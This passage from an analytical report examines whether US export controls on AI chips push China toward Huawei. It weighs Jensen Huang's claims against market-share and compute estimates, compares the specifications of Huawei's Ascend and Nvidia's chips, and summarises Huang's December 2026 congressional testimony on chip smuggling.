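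Nvidia's claim that the controls send customers to competitors passes this test. In 2024 Nvidia listed this as a possibility. In its quarterly report of May 2025, it said that "our competitive position has been harmed by export controls" and that the controls had already led some foreign governments to ask its customers to buy from its rivals. It also warned that if the most popular open-source models ran on competitors' platforms, its own would lose influence, the same argument Huang makes about Chinese developers. People with less at stake agree with parts of Nvidia's argument. An essay in Phenomenal World (2025), a political economy magazine critical of American tech companies, judged the Biden-era controls "at least as likely to have spurred Chinese innovation as to have contained it".

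In the same report, Nvidia warned investors that the Chinese government might encourage customers to buy from local companies, and that a Chinese energy-efficiency plan for data centres could shut out some Nvidia products. So Nvidia's management knew before the campaign began that Beijing could close the market even if Washington reopened it. This seriously weakens the dependence argument, and Huang should have said more about it in his public case against the controls.

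The claim that "Huawei has got China covered" is also somewhat at odds with the $50 billion figure. If Huawei could supply everything that Chinese companies need, they would have little reason to spend $50 billion a year on Nvidia's chips. Huang could answer that they would buy Nvidia's chips if they could and use Huawei's if they had to. But in that case the ban does leave them worse off, as its supporters intended.

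### Can Huawei be close behind and China still come to depend on Nvidia?

Ren Zhengfei, Huawei's founder, told Chinese state media in June 2025 that its chips were one generation behind, which agrees with what Huang told CNBC. A chip one generation behind is good enough to fall back on, but for now most buyers would still prefer Nvidia's, especially if their software already runs on CUDA. Selling to them now could keep them from ever switching. This is the most sensible reading of Huang's position, and it explains why he talks as if the matter were urgent.

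Keeping China dependent on Nvidia only works if the chips Nvidia is allowed to sell there stay better than Huawei's. Gordon noted in August 2025 that Chinese companies might soon offer better products than those chips. Each time Huawei improves, Washington has to permit a stronger Nvidia chip or give up on keeping China dependent. The campaign followed this pattern. Nvidia regained permission to sell the H20 in July, Huang was talking about selling Blackwell in China by August, and permission for the H200 followed in December.

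In May 2025, Huang said that Huawei's technology was probably comparable to Nvidia's H200, which Trump approved for sale to China seven months later. If he was right, selling the H200 would give China little that it lacked, but only CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, would tie Chinese buyers to the company. If he was wrong and the H200 is much better, Chinese buyers would be more likely to depend on it, but it would also help Chinese AI much more. Huang therefore can't claim both that the sale is harmless and that it would make China heavily dependent on Nvidia, unless CUDA alone is enough to create that dependence.

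If Huawei can make more chips than it sells, it may lose an order for each H200 that Nvidia sells in China, as Huang and Sacks argue. But if Huawei already sells every chip it can make, Nvidia's sales take little business from it and mostly add to China's total compute.

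## Huawei against Nvidia in 2026: sales, chips and testimony to Congress

By mid-2026 Huawei was outselling Nvidia in China. According to *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026), a June Associated Press story reprinted by ABC News, the brokerage Bernstein estimated that Nvidia and Huawei each had about 40% of the Chinese market in 2025. Bernstein expected Nvidia's share to fall to around 8% in 2026 and Huawei's to rise to about 50%. Rui Ma, founder of Tech Buzz China, told the Associated Press that Chinese demand for AI chips still exceeded supply.

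Huang had put Nvidia's share at 50% in May 2025 and at zero that October. Bernstein's 40% doesn't necessarily contradict him, because it covers all of 2025, including the months before April when Nvidia could still sell the H20.

Bernstein's figures give companies other than Nvidia and Huawei about 20% of the market in 2025 and 42% in 2026. Of the 32 percentage points Nvidia was due to lose, Huawei would gain only about 10 and these other companies about 22. Most of them are probably Chinese designers such as Cambricon, Baidu and Alibaba. This supports Huang's claim that shutting Nvidia out helps Chinese chipmakers, but it makes the single Chinese rival to CUDA that he fears less likely, since developers may have to write for several kinds of chip.

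Permission to sell the H200 did little to stop Nvidia's decline in China. When Trump agreed to the sales, the Chinese government was already steering buyers towards domestic chips. Fox Business reported that the US had approved licences for some Chinese customers by the time Huang returned from a trip to Beijing with Trump in May 2026, but Nvidia still included nothing from China in its forecast.

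*China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, called China's refusal of the H20 "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to get better chips. Trump then offered better chips, but Beijing still discouraged companies from buying them. Beijing may be waiting for Blackwell, or it may underestimate its own shortage, which McGuire also thought possible. The simplest explanation is that China's leaders will accept a shortage for some years to build an industry that Washington cannot cut off. If so, Huang's remedy of letting Nvidia sell again came too late to work in 2026, though it might have worked earlier.

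### How far behind the chips are

McGuire used the plans that Nvidia and Huawei published in March and September 2025 to compare the best chip each company sold or expected to sell in each period. The comparison used total processing performance, a measure that also appears in the US export rules. It is a chip's operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works with, so a chip does not score higher just for using shorter, less precise numbers. Nvidia's best chip was about five times as powerful as Huawei's in late 2025 and was due to be seventeen times as powerful by the second half of 2027.

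Huawei's gap with Nvidia is widening partly because the Ascend 950 series, which Huawei plans to release in 2026, scores lower than the 910C, its best chip of 2025. McGuire suspected that Chinese factories were struggling to make powerful chips in quantity, and that TSMC had made most or all of the silicon in Huawei's earlier chips.

Good evidence supports that suspicion. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing power, cites a teardown of the 910C that found processor dies (the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic) from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. TSMC made nearly three million Ascend dies in 2023 and 2024 despite the US ban, according to McGuire. The 950 depends much more on SMIC. Huawei gave it two dies of about 400 square millimetres, down from 665 in the 910C, probably because a smaller die is less likely to contain a flaw.

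When Huang told Bloomberg in May 2025 that Huawei's technology was probably comparable to an H200, Huawei's best chip, the 910C, contained Taiwanese silicon that US rules barred Huawei from buying. The 910C shows that Huawei can design a strong chip and that enforcement had failed, but it is much weaker evidence of what Huawei can make with Chinese suppliers alone.

### Total compute in 2026

In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated how much computing power Huawei and Nvidia would produce that year. It measured each chip in "H100-equivalents", meaning the chip's arithmetic speed divided by that of Nvidia's H100. Huawei's 1.5 million chips would total 880,000 H100-equivalents, and Nvidia's 5.9 million chips would total 23 million.

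Huawei's average chip therefore has about 0.59 times the computing power of an H100, and Nvidia's about 3.9 times. Nvidia makes roughly four times as many chips, each about 6.6 times as powerful on average, so Huawei's total compute is about 1/26 of Nvidia's, or 3.8%. At the end of Epoch AI's range most favourable to Huawei, it is 6%.

McGuire had reached a similar result nine months earlier using assumed production figures. In the more generous of two scenarios, Huawei made 800,000 chips in 2025, two million in 2026 and four million in 2027, but its output as a share of Nvidia's still fell from 5% to 4% to 2%. McGuire chose 800,000 because it was double the highest public estimate. Epoch AI now thinks Huawei did make that many chips in 2025.

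Outsiders had therefore underestimated Huawei's production, as Huang often said. But doubling the number of chips raised Huawei's share of total compute by only two or three percentage points. The two analyses rely on many of the same published specifications, so they are not fully independent. McGuire was also arguing for keeping the controls.

The shortage of HBM is currently the main limit on Huawei's output. Epoch AI expects only about 240,000 of the 1.5 million chips to use Chinese HBM. It expects another 750,000 to use slower memory that Chinese factories can make in quantity, 80,000 to use smuggled HBM, and 430,000 to be older 910Cs with foreign HBM, mostly from a stockpile that Chinese companies built before the US restricted sales in December 2024. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. The 910Cs make up 29% of Huawei's chips that year but nearly 40% of its computing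 power, because each is equivalent to about 0.8 of an H100, while a 950 is equivalent to only half. Replacing them with 950s would reduce Huawei's total computing power even if it made the same number of chips.

With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output would stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Chinese memory makers are expanding fast, and Epoch AI expects Nvidia's supply of usable HBM to fall from 73 times Huawei's in 2026 to 11 times in 2028. But over the same period, the computing power Nvidia gets from each gigabyte of memory should rise from 2.7 times Huawei's to nine times. Together, these ratios put Nvidia's output at about 200 times Huawei's in 2026 and 100 times in 2028. On an optimistic assumption about Chinese memory production, Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, still less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

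These forecasts depend on factories that don't exist yet and on Nvidia keeping to its schedule, which has already slipped for one of its larger systems. The estimate of smuggled memory is especially weak, since Epoch AI inferred it from unusual revenue at two distributors and calls it "highly speculative". But the gap for 2026 is so large that errors in these estimates could not close it.

Legal H200 sales would add much more computing power in China than Huawei could soon supply. McGuire considered a case in which Nvidia sold three million H200s there in a year. An H200 does arithmetic as fast as an H100, so those chips would provide more than three times the computing power of Huawei's entire 2026 output. Chinese demand already exceeds supply, so few of those sales would replace sales of Huawei chips.

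### Why estimates of the Ascend 950 differ

Industry analysts told the Associated Press that the 950 series was "by some measures" roughly comparable to the H200. Epoch AI rates it at half an H100. Both comparisons can be right because they refer to different kinds of work and the 950 comes in two versions.

| Chip | 8-bit arithmetic (petaflops) | 4-bit arithmetic (petaflops) | Memory (GB) | Memory speed (TB per second) |
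|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 1 | 2 | 128 | 1.6 |
| Ascend 950DT | 1 | 2 | 144 | 4.0 |
| Nvidia H100 | 2 | no direct support | 80 | 3.4 |
| Nvidia H200 | 2 | no direct support | 141 | 4.8 |

A petaflop is a million billion operations per second. Halving the number of bits in each number roughly doubles a chip's speed but makes its calculations less precise. Huawei's 950 reaches two petaflops with 4-bit numbers, and Nvidia's H200 reaches two with 8-bit numbers. When both chips use 8-bit numbers, the 950 is half as fast. It matches the H200 on models that work well with 4-bit numbers, because the H200 has no circuits built for them. Nvidia's newer chips do have such circuits, and its B300 reaches 13.5 petaflops with 4-bit numbers, nearly seven times the 950's speed.

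Memory speed matters most when a model is producing its answer. The model first processes the whole prompt at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic. It then writes the answer piece by piece, and the chip has to read the model's weights from memory again for every piece. Huawei designed the 950PR for the first stage, where its slow memory does limited harm. The 950DT is for the second, and its memory is nearly as fast as the H200's. The strongest case for calling Huawei's chips comparable to the H200 is therefore a 950DT running a trained model. There will be few 950DTs in 2026, perhaps 320,000, and Epoch AI expects those to have 96 gigabytes of memory instead of 144.

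Training is harder, because the software has to keep thousands of linked chips busy for weeks. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek still could not complete a training run and went back to Nvidia. DeepSeek's researchers found that the 910C performs about 60% as well as an H100, according to McGuire, though on paper it has about 80% of the arithmetic speed. If the 950 falls as far short of its specifications, it would deliver less than half the performance of an H100 in training.

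### Huawei's case

Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, conceded in June 2025 that its individual chips were one generation behind, but argued that connecting them in clusters could make up for it. The one-generation estimate was fair for the 910C, at least on paper, because Nvidia had only recently replaced the H100. But it understates the gap for the 950, which has half the arithmetic speed of the H100, a chip Nvidia first shipped in 2022. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to trail by three to four years until at least 2030.

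He Tingbo, who runs Huawei's chip business, was less specific in 2026. She said, when asked how Huawei's technology compared with its rivals', that the company had "found pretty good solutions" and that only time would tell who could "walk faster".

Clusters are Huawei's strongest point. Its CloudMatrix system connects 384 Ascend chips so that any chip can exchange data with any other at full speed, while the equivalent Nvidia system has 72 chips. Huawei planned to ship a system of 8,192 chips, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, in late 2026. At that size the network cannot connect every pair of chips at full speed, so nearby chips communicate quickly but distant ones share links that may be congested.

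Such a system suits the many large models that consist of separate parts, called experts, and use only a few of them for each piece of text. Engineers can spread the experts over thousands of chips, so no single chip has to hold or compute very much. Huawei hasn't published the figures that outsiders would need to judge how well the SuperPoD handles this work.

Linking chips makes a single system more powerful but does not give Huawei more chips. McGuire calculated that even in the generous scenario Huawei could build about 600 SuperPoDs by 2027, while Nvidia would build almost 300,000 much smaller systems. A few large Chinese data centres could therefore be competitive while China as a whole remained short of computing power.

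Price also helps Huawei a little. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei's 950DT costs about $20,000 and Nvidia's B300 about $40,000. At those prices, the B300 provides about 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar, but the two chips provide the same memory speed per dollar, which matters more for some parts of running models.

Huawei strengthened its case in September 2026, when it presented a faster timetable for its next chips. It now aims to make its chips seven times as powerful over two generations, up from an earlier target of four times. Epoch AI's full report used the earlier target, but Somala and Bye (2026) took the new one into account in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Epoch AI's summary of the report. Some of the improvement comes from redesigning the chips for shorter numbers, so it will help most with models that can use such numbers. Somala and Bye still expected Huawei to be about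 four years behind in 2030, because SMIC cannot buy the machines it needs to pack transistors as densely as TSMC does.

The same report partly supports Huang's warning about software. Huawei's alternative to CUDA, called CANN, is far less mature, but the controls push more Chinese developers to use it, and their work exposes faults that Huawei can fix. Epoch AI thinks this process has barely begun and that Chinese AI companies "still reach for Nvidia hardware when they can get it".

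### What Huang told Congress

Huang lost his post as chief executive in November 2026 and regained it later that month. He answered questions from two House committees on 1 December and from the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December. His position changed most on smuggling. In 2025 he had said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion".

On 1 December Huang said he had seen reports of smuggling and did not deny them, but he would not say whether he stood by his earlier remarks, according to *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026), a summary by the House Foreign Affairs Committee's Republican majority. Two days later he told Tim Scott, the Senate committee's chairman, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026). NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*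 (2026) described this as his first acknowledgement that smugglers had taken Nvidia's advanced chips to China.

He said the smuggling happened after computer makers had bought the chips and built them into systems for data centres. He believed Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it thought was diverting them. That could be true even if Nvidia had not looked hard for diversion.

In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang conceded that he "did not see clearly enough, until recently, NVIDIA's place in geopolitics". CBS News' *Huang's testimony contrasts with past remarks on China and chips* (2026) reports that he was previously certain that China was not using American chips to train its weapons. Under questioning in the House, he said he was not familiar with the military uses of Nvidia's technology and would defer to the government, according to the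 House Foreign Affairs Committee. His assurance in July 2025 that China's military would not rely on American chips therefore deserves little weight.

Huang kept to his main argument, writing that the United States is best served when the world builds its AI infrastructure on American technology. He told Senator Katie Britt that older American chips should compete abroad if the government allowed it, which Britt called "totally unacceptable". But he also wrote that America should always get the best chips first and have more of them than any other country, and he did not mention Huawei in the statement. In the House he accepted the need for strong licensing rules on advanced chips, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026). His tone had been very different in Taipei, where he told journalists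 that the controls were a failure.

In her opening statement, Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of lying to justify his sales to China (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). Scott cited reports that Chinese developers were also remotely using advanced American chips in data centres in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand.

Smuggling and remote use of Nvidia chips both suggest that Huawei cannot meet Chinese demand. Companies that buy smuggled Nvidia computers have to go through intermediaries and cannot count on the maker's support. Those that still buy them either prefer Nvidia's chips or cannot get enough of Huawei's. Both explanations conflict with Huang's statements that Huawei "has got China covered" and that China has "all the chips they need".

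They fit better with his claim that Chinese developers would rather stay with Nvidia, since some still try hard to get its chips four years after the first controls. But nobody has a reliable count of the smuggled chips, and a shortage would make buyers seek out Nvidia's products even if they had no preference for CUDA.
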